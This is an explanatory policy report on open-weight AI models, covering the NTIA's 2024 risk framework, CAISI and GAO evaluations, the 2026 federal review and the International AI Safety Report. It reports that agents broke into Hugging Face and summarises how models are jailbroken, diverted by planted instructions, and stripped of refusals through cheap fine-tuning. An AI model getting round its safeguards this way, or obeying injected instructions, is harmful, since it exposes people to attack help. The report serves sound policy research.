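10. the types of information it can process, such as text, images or genetic data

The list does not include how easily users can remove a model's safeguards. The NTIA said that the list was not exhaustive and that it went beyond the order's definition, which already covers models that users can easily modify. But the list repeats one part of that definition, the number of parameters, and leaves out ease of modification, which is arguably more relevant to open weights.

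The government would consider intervening once a risk crosses its threshold and the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. It could then ban publication of a class of models, allow the public to use them only on hosted services, give the weights to approved users, or require hosting sites to keep them off their platforms. The NTIA wanted significant evidence before any such restriction. It also expected that the government could often reduce a risk more effectively by other means, such as better filters for fraudulent email or controls on dangerous materials.

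This standard puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. The agency had found the evidence inconclusive in both directions, so publication continued by default. Someone who gave more weight to the fact that a release can't be undone might instead have asked developers to show that a model was safe enough to publish.

### The decision grid

In an appendix, the NTIA used a grid to show how an agency might apply the plan to one risk, that AI will enable more people to make a weapon. It presented the grid as an illustration of the process, not a proposal for actual thresholds.

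Officials would need to know how much specialised training a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, and where that person can get the materials. To find out, experts could start by red-teaming leading open and closed models, which means trying to get dangerous help from them. The answers lead to one or more options:

- **0:** do nothing
- **1:** restrict open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of models
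- **2:** restrict specific materials
- **3:** put security controls on services that fine-tune closed models with certain data, such as biological or chemical data

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Specialised master's degree | Specialised doctorate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
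| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The NTIA gives an example in which a person with a specialised master's degree can use a language model to make a weapon, with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions. In that case, the NTIA says, the government should consider restricting either the relevant class of models or the materials.

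Now suppose that only the supplier is different: it is heavily regulated and may sell only to licensed buyers. The entry changes to 0, and the government does nothing about the model. The model is just as capable and its refusals are just as easy to remove, but the person can't easily get the materials.

The grid doesn't account for how hard it is to remove a model's safeguards. Two models with the same abilities get the same entry even if removing the refusals costs $200 for one and $2 million for the other. The only option that deals with altering a model is the control on fine-tuning services, which applies only to closed models.

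Removable safeguards could still affect the result, depending on how experts test the model. If they test it with its refusals intact, they might find that it helps only people with doctorates, who would have to buy from a heavily regulated supplier, and the entry would be 0. If they remove the refusals first, they might find that a hobbyist could make the weapon. The entry would then be 1, and the government should consider restricting the weights. The NTIA didn't say which version experts should test.

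### Evidence that arrives too late

The most serious objection to waiting for evidence is that it may come too late. The NTIA conceded that, unless research and monitoring improved, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions "might arise only after" developers had released the models in question. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, and their results can't measure in advance what a future model will add. Once an open-weight model is released, restrictions can't prevent people from keeping and altering copies.

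The NTIA argued that immediately prohibiting some or all open weights would limit the government's ability to gather the evidence it needs. Researchers, regulators and civil society groups would learn less about the technology, including whether the balance of risks and benefits was changing. This is a good argument against a broad ban, because much of what the agency knew about removing safeguards came from experiments on downloadable models such as Llama 2.

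The reply is less convincing against narrower measures. Access for vetted researchers or a staged release, both of which the NTIA had described, would produce evidence before the weights are published, which is irreversible. Anthony Barrett, a commenter the NTIA cites, recommended that developers first offer limited access and publish the weights only after enough time had passed without substantial harm. Such schemes would let fewer people study the model, but they would not stop research altogether.

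The NTIA's plan therefore relies heavily on closed models for early warning of dangerous abilities. If a closed model shows such an ability a year before any open one does, officials can study the ability, and the provider can still withdraw the model. The plan offers much less protection if the gap is only a few months, or if tests of closed models reveal little about what people could do with altered open ones.

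### Reactions to the report

The NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024. Its head, Alan Davidson, told the Associated Press that there had been "a strong narrative about risk" a year earlier and that the report took "a more balanced view". *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (O'Brien, 2024) also noted that JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice-president, supported open-source AI and had warned that big technology companies wanted regulation to protect their position.

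In a fact sheet, the NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as support for making the key components of powerful models widely available. That description is more favourable to openness than the report's finding that the evidence was insufficient either way.

Groups that favour openness welcomed the report. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy organisation, said the agency had correctly found that many of the supposed reasons for restriction lacked concrete evidence. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who had co-written the marginal-risk paper with Kapoor, said in a statement reported by MeriTalk that there was "not yet enough evidence of novel risks" to warrant new restrictions. He thought the evidence of benefits was much clearer. New America's Open Technology Institute, in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s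 Economy* (2024), praised the report's attention to how open models can help public safety, research and competition. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models*, read the report as encouraging small organisations and calling for responsible development.

Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argued in *NTIA's Balanced Approach* (2024) that the agency's plan was more than "wait and see" because it called for investment in staff and monitoring. Venzke wanted the government to regulate harmful uses of AI, for instance by enforcing civil rights law and requiring audits, rather than restrict the publication of weights. This approach is suited to policing employers and lenders, whom regulators can identify and sue. It does less to stop someone who plans a crime and removes a model's refusals in private, because what they plan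 is already illegal and the authorities may not find out until after the harm is done.

In March 2024, before the NTIA's report came out, the Center for AI Policy made the opposing case in *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights*. It asked the agency for better methods of predicting when highly capable AI would arrive, and for measures to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The NTIA recommended more monitoring but left restrictions on weights for a future government to decide.

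## What has the US government done about open weights since the NTIA report?

The US government has carried out part of the plan the NTIA recommended in July 2024. It tests some open-weight models and publishes the results, which is part of the evidence collection the NTIA recommended as a first step. It has not published thresholds for deciding when such a model is too dangerous to release, or restricted the publication of weights. In August 2026, according to several news organisations, officials left open-weight models out of a new federal review of the most capable AI models.

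### The change of administration

In January 2025, on his first day in office, President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Lewis Brisbois, 2026). This ended the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which had given officials a reason to ask what a model could do after someone removed its refusals. It didn't lift any limits on publishing weights, because the order had set none.

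WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the actions that followed. A second executive order in January 2025 aimed to reduce the regulatory burden on AI companies, and another in December 2025 sought to counter state AI laws. In March 2026, the administration sent Congress recommendations for a single federal approach.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is now responsible for testing models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. He also directed it to assess how widely people use foreign AI systems, and whether these systems have security flaws or spread foreign influence.

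The NTIA wanted the government to monitor open-weight models regardless of where they came from. CAISI's instructions on Chinese models are based on the developer's nationality, but in practice they cover many open-weight models because the leading Chinese developers publish their weights.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update to R1) and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The gap between the best US model and the best DeepSeek model was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the US model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

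CAISI also tested the models' safeguards. When it used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models. In another test, CAISI gave AI agents tasks and tried to divert them with malicious instructions. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to obey these instructions than agents based on leading US models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

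CAISI ran the weights on local machines rather than using DeepSeek's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so its results describe the models people can download. They don't show how much risk open weights add, because CAISI was comparing Chinese models with American ones, including gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. Someone who removes a model's refusals no longer needs a jailbreak, so the gap between 94 and 8 per cent would be of little use in judging altered copies. In October 2026, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that models without refusals had failed one non-profit's safety test every time.

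Two later CAISI evaluations focused on the models' capabilities. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 in cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics. In May, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months, but CAISI also used tests with unpublished questions, and V4 Pro did worse on some of these. CAISI examined V4 Pro's capabilities and running costs but reported no tests of its safeguards.

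### Measuring the gap

To combine the results of many tests, CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, which researchers developed for human exams. Models take the place of students and tasks the place of exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

A model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where an extra 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times as high. CAISI can then estimate how far a Chinese model is behind by comparing its score with those of US models over time.

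This gap is close to the NTIA's policymaking runway, although CAISI compares countries and the NTIA wanted to compare open models with closed ones. A better example of the runway is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, and its cybersecurity abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026.

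That is a gap of about six months overall and four months in cybersecurity. The match is approximate because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI wrote.

The gap with the strongest closed models also varied by subject. CAISI reported these scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench (building attacks from known software flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
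| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 was far behind in cybersecurity but nearly level on GPQA, a set of science questions. GPQA doesn't test knowledge of weapons, so a high score is not evidence that a model could help build one. But if someone removes its refusals, a model with this much scientific knowledge could probably provide more harmful information than the models the NTIA considered in 2024.

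### Did CAISI remove the models' refusals?

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards only by changing the prompts. It ran the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers without adding any filters, as a user might. It then sent the model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, all with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

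The model was much more likely to help when the purpose was less obvious. CAISI gave it ten multi-step tasks that required developing working attacks on software, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct.

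CAISI did not test any model in this assessment with its trained refusals removed. It also did not measure how much money, skill or time it takes to remove safeguards, or how well a model works afterwards. It acknowledged that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well these resist jailbreaks, and described its results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse.

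The omission makes little difference for developing software attacks, because GLM-5.2 helps with those anyway. It matters more in biology, where the model refuses some questions. With its refusals removed, the model might answer those questions accurately or produce convincing nonsense, and CAISI's results don't show which. OpenAI had shown with gpt-oss that a developer can run this kind of test before publishing the weights, and a government laboratory could do the same once it has a copy.

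When CAISI measured the abilities of three closed models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, it used versions with the outer filters switched off so that refusals would interfere less with the results. These versions still had their trained refusals.

### A test before the weights came out

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier but planned to publish the weights later, by 27 July. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests that CAISI and AISI could run (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

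On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent (slightly more than in CAISI's earlier report). Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it in 20 tasks on average.

The two institutes also asked Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. (The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.)

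Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this, so an attacker would not have needed to remove them. The NTIA had recommended testing open-weight models before publication, and the institutes did this days before the release. But the NTIA had also wanted officials to compare the results with a threshold, and neither institute said what score would have justified objecting to the release.

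### The federal review of 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asking AI companies to let the government see their most capable models before release. Two months earlier, Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls the order a marked change from Trump's largely hands-off approach. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly avoids creating a licensing system for developing or publishing models.

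According to Tom's Hardware, the government can have access to qualifying models for up to 30 days before a wider release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Three agencies, including NIST and the National Security Agency, must write a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. The benchmark is the closest the government has come to the thresholds the NTIA recommended, but outsiders can't see what it measures or tell whether the agencies test models with their refusals removed.

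Information about how the review treats open-weight models comes mainly from anonymous sources. Officials discussed the framework with AI companies in a private meeting on 4 August. That day, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the framework applied only to closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempted US companies' open models (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). A Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, reported that the government would not test Chinese open-weight models either.

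Officials at the same meeting were considering adding open-weight models to the framework later, according to sources cited in Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. The White House had no immediate comment on the exemption, according to NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*, and has reportedly decided to keep the framework private.

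At a conference in Las Vegas, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross gave the closest thing to an official explanation. He said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, which had a "tremendous role", and that the framework should be flexible. He argued that formal regulation would damage the industry and be out of date within 48 hours. In the remarks Bloomberg reported, he did not confirm the exemption or mention that users can remove a model's safeguards.

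The NTIA treated tests of closed models as early warning about open ones, which is one argument for the exemption. A review limited to state-of-the-art hacking abilities would also have missed GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, judging by their published scores, even if it had covered open weights. And a Chinese developer might decline to take part in a voluntary American review.

Yet a review before release is more useful for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The reported framework lets the government examine closed models, which companies can still control after release, while open-weight models go unexamined unless CAISI tests them separately.

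Much of the criticism was about secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme worked. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the framework. Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, called the decision not to publish the framework disappointing.

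Others have proposed going further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested an independent regulator, modelled on the one that oversees US stockbrokers, that would give companies a large say in safety reviews. Bloomberg couldn't establish whether his plan would be part of the June order or separate from it.

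### What Congress has seen

The Department of Homeland Security has also shown Congress a model whose refusals had been removed, according to HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in the subject. A demonstration like this shows that a model will answer, but not that its answers would help someone carry out an attack.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested jailbreaks of closed models instead. Its report, published on 18 November 2026, covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), all four at first refused to help plan a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. After the investigators used jailbreaks, each produced a plan in under 12 hours.

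Maggie Hassan, the Democratic senator who requested the investigation, promised an early hearing and raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release. She will be able to arrange the hearing herself because she is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress.

The GAO's results weaken one part of the case for regulating open weights, although they might seem to strengthen the case as a whole. Under the NTIA's marginal-risk test, an open model adds less risk if people can get the same plans from a closed one. However, the investigators needed hours of effort to get plans from closed models, and the companies can now try to block the methods that worked. The GAO didn't test an open-weight model, with or without refusals, so we can't tell from its results how large the difference between open and closed models is.

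### The July letter

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. The companies acknowledged that the models have "real and distinct risks", CBS News reports. They argued mainly that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable abilities to find and fix weaknesses. They also argued that open models make AI more accessible and transparent.

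An incident that month supports the point about defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, staff there tried to use advanced closed models to investigate, but the models' safeguards misclassified their work as an attack and blocked it. The staff used open-weight models for some of the investigation instead.

Amodei replied in a blog post a few days later. He disagreed that open-weight models make safeguards easier to develop, and wrote that they seemed "at least as likely" to make them harder to develop. Anthropic had not signed the letter.

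The companies' argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model as attackers to find flaws and fix them. It is less convincing for biological weapons. If a model with its refusals removed helps someone make a pathogen, defenders with the same model may still need months to produce a vaccine. Each side could therefore be right about a different risk, and a single rule for all open weights would not suit either risk especially well.

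### Export controls

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two closed models, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to make Mythos 5 and Fable 5 available to any foreign person, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026). A company can't switch off a model this way once its weights are published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if the government applies them at the right points.

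One option is to restrict the supply of chips. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and improperly using the outputs of US models to train its own. In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres, including ones in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it took effect on 19 November. Such a rule may slow the development of new Chinese models, but it doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded or make it harder to remove those models' refusals.

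Some commentators want restrictions on the models themselves. An article in Just Security proposes testing and restricting Chinese AI, and cites a CAISI test in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. It also concedes that open weights protect American users from some risks, because users can inspect the models and run them on their own hardware. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. The NTIA left the same question open two years earlier.

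China may restrict some exports of model weights before the United States does. On 16 October 2026, its government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models above certain thresholds. These include 10²⁶ calculations in training, two trillion parameters and a place in the global top ten on relevant rankings, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Access through apps, websites and APIs would remain exempt. The public could comment until 15 November, but companies had to start registering relevant exports immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It was still unclear what would count as exporting a model. If the final rules cover publishing weights online, fewer of the most capable Chinese models may be available to download, whatever the United States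 decides.

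## What does the International AI Safety Report conclude about removable safeguards?

In the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards much more easily than a closed model's, and that nobody can recall the weights once they are released. They doubt that any technical defence yet solves this. They don't say whether governments should restrict open weights, because the report's remit excludes policy recommendations.

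Unlike CAISI, which tests individual models, the International AI Safety Report reviews published research. It has appeared as an interim report (May 2024), two full editions (January 2025 and February 2026) and two shorter updates between them (October and November 2025). Over that time, the report became more definite about how easily people can remove safeguards and less confident about the marginal-risk test.

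### A scientific report without recommendations

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 agreed, along with the EU and the United Nations, to support a scientific report on advanced AI. In the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) describes the aim as a shared, science-based understanding that keeps up with the technology. He says the UK government, which provides much of the administrative support, agreed to give the scientists complete independence.

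Bengio has final responsibility for the content. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including a writing team of over 30. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, but its members give only technical feedback and do not endorse any policy. Companies also comment on drafts, and in 2026 these included Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open-weight models, and Anthropic, which keeps its models closed.

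An official from the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the interim report, but the 2026 edition does not list the United States among the countries that nominated members. This probably affects the report's standing in Washington more than its content, since the panel doesn't write the text.

The International AI Safety Report presents evidence and lists options on open weights, but does not recommend a policy. Anyone who cites it as a case for banning open weights, or for leaving them alone, is adding their own judgement. Ministers do express opinions in the forewords. For example, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls "responsible openness of AI models" essential, which is his view rather than a scientific finding.

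Bengio and colleagues come close to a recommendation in one sentence of the 2026 edition, where they tell developers to assess an open-weight model's risks before publishing it, so as to prevent catastrophes. They want developers to run the same tests as for closed models, plus additional ones because people can fine-tune the model and remove its protections. They don't describe the additional tests, but their reasoning suggests tampering evaluations. The NTIA had asked for tests before publication but hadn't said that testers should try to remove the refusals. Bengio and colleagues address developers and don't say whether governments should make such testing compulsory.

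### The interim report of May 2024

The interim report discussed open models, which it called "open-source", in only part of one long paragraph, in a chapter on factors that contribute to many different risks. That paragraph was mainly about how fast a fault in any popular AI model could spread around the world. It said that once a developer has released an open model, there is "no practical way to erase the model from the market".

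The International AI Safety Report also describes advantages of openness. More people can look for faults in an open model, and its developer can repair them and encourage users to install the new version. People can also customise the model, and some customised versions may not share the original's faults. But the report warns that neither repairs nor customisation can prevent deliberate misuse, because a person who wants a harmful version has no reason to install the repaired one.

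The paragraph did not compare how easily people can remove the safeguards of open and closed models. Elsewhere in the chapter, the report stated that users can get around the safeguards of AI models in general "with relative ease", for example through jailbreaks. Two months later, the NTIA made the comparison and judged that direct access to the weights makes safeguards easier to defeat.

The interim report discussed tamper resistance only in its treatment of unlearning. Ideally, it said, a model that has unlearned a dangerous capability should not regain it even after a small amount of fine-tuning. Existing methods often did not achieve this and could also damage useful knowledge. Elsewhere, the report said that safety training may not fully remove harmful knowledge because developers use very little human feedback compared with the trillions of pieces of data in pre-training, which helps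 explain why so much is left to recover.

The International AI Safety Report says that the danger of deliberate misuse depends on a model's marginal risk. It expressly states that it does not assess the overall impact of open-source models. Bengio and the other writers had also found no strong evidence that the AI systems of the time helped people make biological weapons, which is close to what the NTIA concluded that summer.

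### The first full edition, January 2025

By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* had adopted the term "open-weight". Its summary says that how a developer releases a model is an important factor in evaluating many of the model's risks. It repeats that nobody can withdraw every copy of an open-weight model, and adds that nobody can ensure every copy receives safety updates. Misuse may be "difficult or impossible" for the developer to monitor or mitigate.

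*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of training-data filtering, opens with a quotation from this edition on the benefits and risks of open weights. According to the quotation, open weights give researchers around the world a component that most of them could never afford to develop, but releasing them can also help people misuse a model or perpetuate its flaws and biases.

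The largest change was in the treatment of marginal risk. The May 2024 version of the report used the idea in passing, while the version published eight months later reported a consensus in its favour. That consensus covered what to compare open models with, but not how large the marginal risk is or how to measure it.

### The updates of October and November 2025

The first update, in October, covered AI capabilities and their risks, including progress in mathematics, programming and autonomous work, and new evidence on biological risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each applied stronger protections to new models after failing to rule out that the models could help someone create biological weapons. These protections included tighter security, usage controls and real-time monitoring. A company that published the weights of such a model would immediately lose the usage controls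 and the monitoring.

The second update, from November, is more pessimistic about open weights than either earlier report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, judge that techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models "remain immature". They cite analyses that found many open-weight models that people had fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

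The International AI Safety Report also states that altered open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. This evidence is strong because it concerns harm that has already happened, while most of the evidence about weapons comes from tests.

Of the defences the update covers, unlearning fares badly because a little fine-tuning can undo it. Researchers have also tried to remove whole concepts, such as violence, from a model's internal representations. This blocks some misuse, but people who know how to fine-tune a model can often reverse it. Jain and colleagues (2023), whom O'Brien and colleagues quote, offer an explanation. Their study found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" that hides them, and a little more training on a relevant task brings them back. Filtering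 the pre-training data appears to hold up better.

Someone who alters a model for one narrow purpose may also weaken other safeguards without meaning to. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

Other techniques help trace open-weight models after release. Developers can hide an identifying pattern, called a watermark, in the weights, and researchers are working on ways to tell whether one model is a fine-tuned version of another. Investigators could use these techniques to find out where an altered model came from, even if it had circulated on dark-web forums. But the tracing would happen after the safeguards had been removed, and perhaps after the harm was done. Bengio and colleagues also worry that very broad tracking could turn into surveillance of legitimate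 research.

### The 2026 argument

In its section on open-weight models, the second full edition says that developers can train both open and closed models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can undo this training, fine-tune the model to be better at harmful tasks, or delete code meant to prevent harmful uses. Open weights therefore let more people use and extend a model's abilities for malicious purposes, without any oversight.

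Bengio and colleagues write that many users "will not have the skill or incentive" to remove safeguards. They are concerned about highly motivated malicious actors.

The point about incentive is sound, because most people who download a model want it for ordinary work. The point about skill is weaker, because downloading a model that somebody else has altered takes much less skill than altering one. The November update had reported that numerous altered models were already in circulation, but the 2026 section doesn't mention them when it discusses skill. It also leaves out the image generators, the clearest case of people using altered models to do harm.

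Bengio and colleagues add that attackers can use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. This risk is separate from the removal of safeguards, since an open model could reveal such weaknesses even if its safeguards could not be removed.

The International AI Safety Report now describes release as "irreversible". It claims that hosting sites can deter casual misusers by removing a model, but its only source is the Hugging Face page of one language model, GPT-4chan, which is weak support for a general claim. The report also notes that people who build products on an open-weight model inherit its faults.

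Elsewhere, the 2026 edition repeats that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help with biological weapons. It also estimates that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Together, these findings suggest that open-weight models may soon raise the same concern without the safeguards that closed-model companies relied on, though the section on open weights doesn't draw this conclusion. The edition considers only evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't cover CAISI's later tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

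### What open weights offer

Publishing weights gives poorer countries and smaller organisations access to models they could not afford to build. People can adapt a model to a minority language or train it to draft legal documents and write up medical notes. Like the NTIA, the International AI Safety Report also mentions better protection of sensitive data.

More outsiders can study an open-weight model, which makes it more likely that someone will find a harmful flaw. The International AI Safety Report adds that this is "not guaranteed", a qualification missing from the interim report's paragraph on open models. It also notes that outsiders can do more if the developer publishes its training data, code and documentation as well as the weights.

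Bengio and colleagues come closest to weighing these benefits against the risks when they discuss weaker models. They write that if a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of publishing its weights may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. They make no such judgement about models that are capable enough to be dangerous, and they don't say where the boundary lies, which is what a regulator would most need to know.

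### The studies behind the main claim

For the claim that people can more easily remove the safeguards of open-weight models, Bengio and colleagues cite nine studies:

- Qi and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the user doesn't intend it.
- Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2.
- Bhardwaj and Poria (2023) used changes to the weights to expose hidden harms and biases.
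- Zhan and colleagues removed protections from GPT-4, a closed model, in an experiment the NTIA had also cited.
- Volkov (2024) removed the safety training from Llama 3, in minutes according to the paper's title.
- Li and colleagues (2024) studied attacks on models that several parties train jointly.
- Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed harmful fine-tuning and the defences against it.
- Che and colleagues (2025) used tampering to test models more rigorously.
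- Pandey and colleagues (2025) examined how ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident.

The reference list identifies seven of the nine as preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. It also lists one of these, by Qi and colleagues, as a conference paper. Seven of the nine date from 2023 or 2024, so most of the evidence is about models that are now old.

Even so, the studies are good evidence that people can remove safeguards cheaply. Separate teams succeeded on several models, and one success is enough to show that a model's safeguards can be removed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for different levels of access to AI, puts the computing cost of Lermen and colleagues' experiment at under $200. This usefully adds to the NTIA's evidence because Gade and colleagues had also spent less than $200, but on a model less than a fifth of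 the size.

The studies are weaker evidence for the comparison with closed models. Only Zhan and colleagues' paper names a closed model in its title, and the attack on that model worked. Bengio and colleagues give no figures for the money, time or skill needed to remove safeguards from either open or closed models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* calls removal "far cheaper" when the weights are public, but it gives a price for Llama 2 models and no comparable figure for GPT-4.

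The comparison is still probably right, because a company that offers fine-tuning keeps control of the altered model. But we can't tell from the nine studies how large the difference is.

The International AI Safety Report understates its sources' findings in one place. It says that people can disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples, citing Qi and colleagues again and Xie and colleagues (2025). But Qi and colleagues also found that harmless data can weaken safety training, and the title of Xie and colleagues' paper refers to fine-tuning on only ten harmless examples. A company that screens customers' data only for harmful material could therefore miss some of the training that weakens safeguards.

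The International AI Safety Report and the NTIA report are not fully independent, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it might appear. Both cite Zhan and colleagues, and the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report also cites the NTIA report on marginal risk. That edition's writing group includes Kapoor and Bommasani, who led the paper on marginal risk that the NTIA used, and Elizabeth Seger, whose 2023 paper was one of the NTIA's main sources on safeguards. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field.

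### Mitigations

The 2026 edition describes measures for several stages of a model's life. Before training, developers can filter dangerous material out of the data. Before release, they can give auditors full access to the model, or publish it in stages to larger and larger groups. After release, companies that build products on the model can report and respond to incidents, and hosting sites can ban models modified for harmful purposes.

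Only data filtering still protects a model after someone downloads it and starts altering it in private. Audits and staged release can reveal a danger in time for the developer to withhold the weights, so they help only if the developer is willing to do so.

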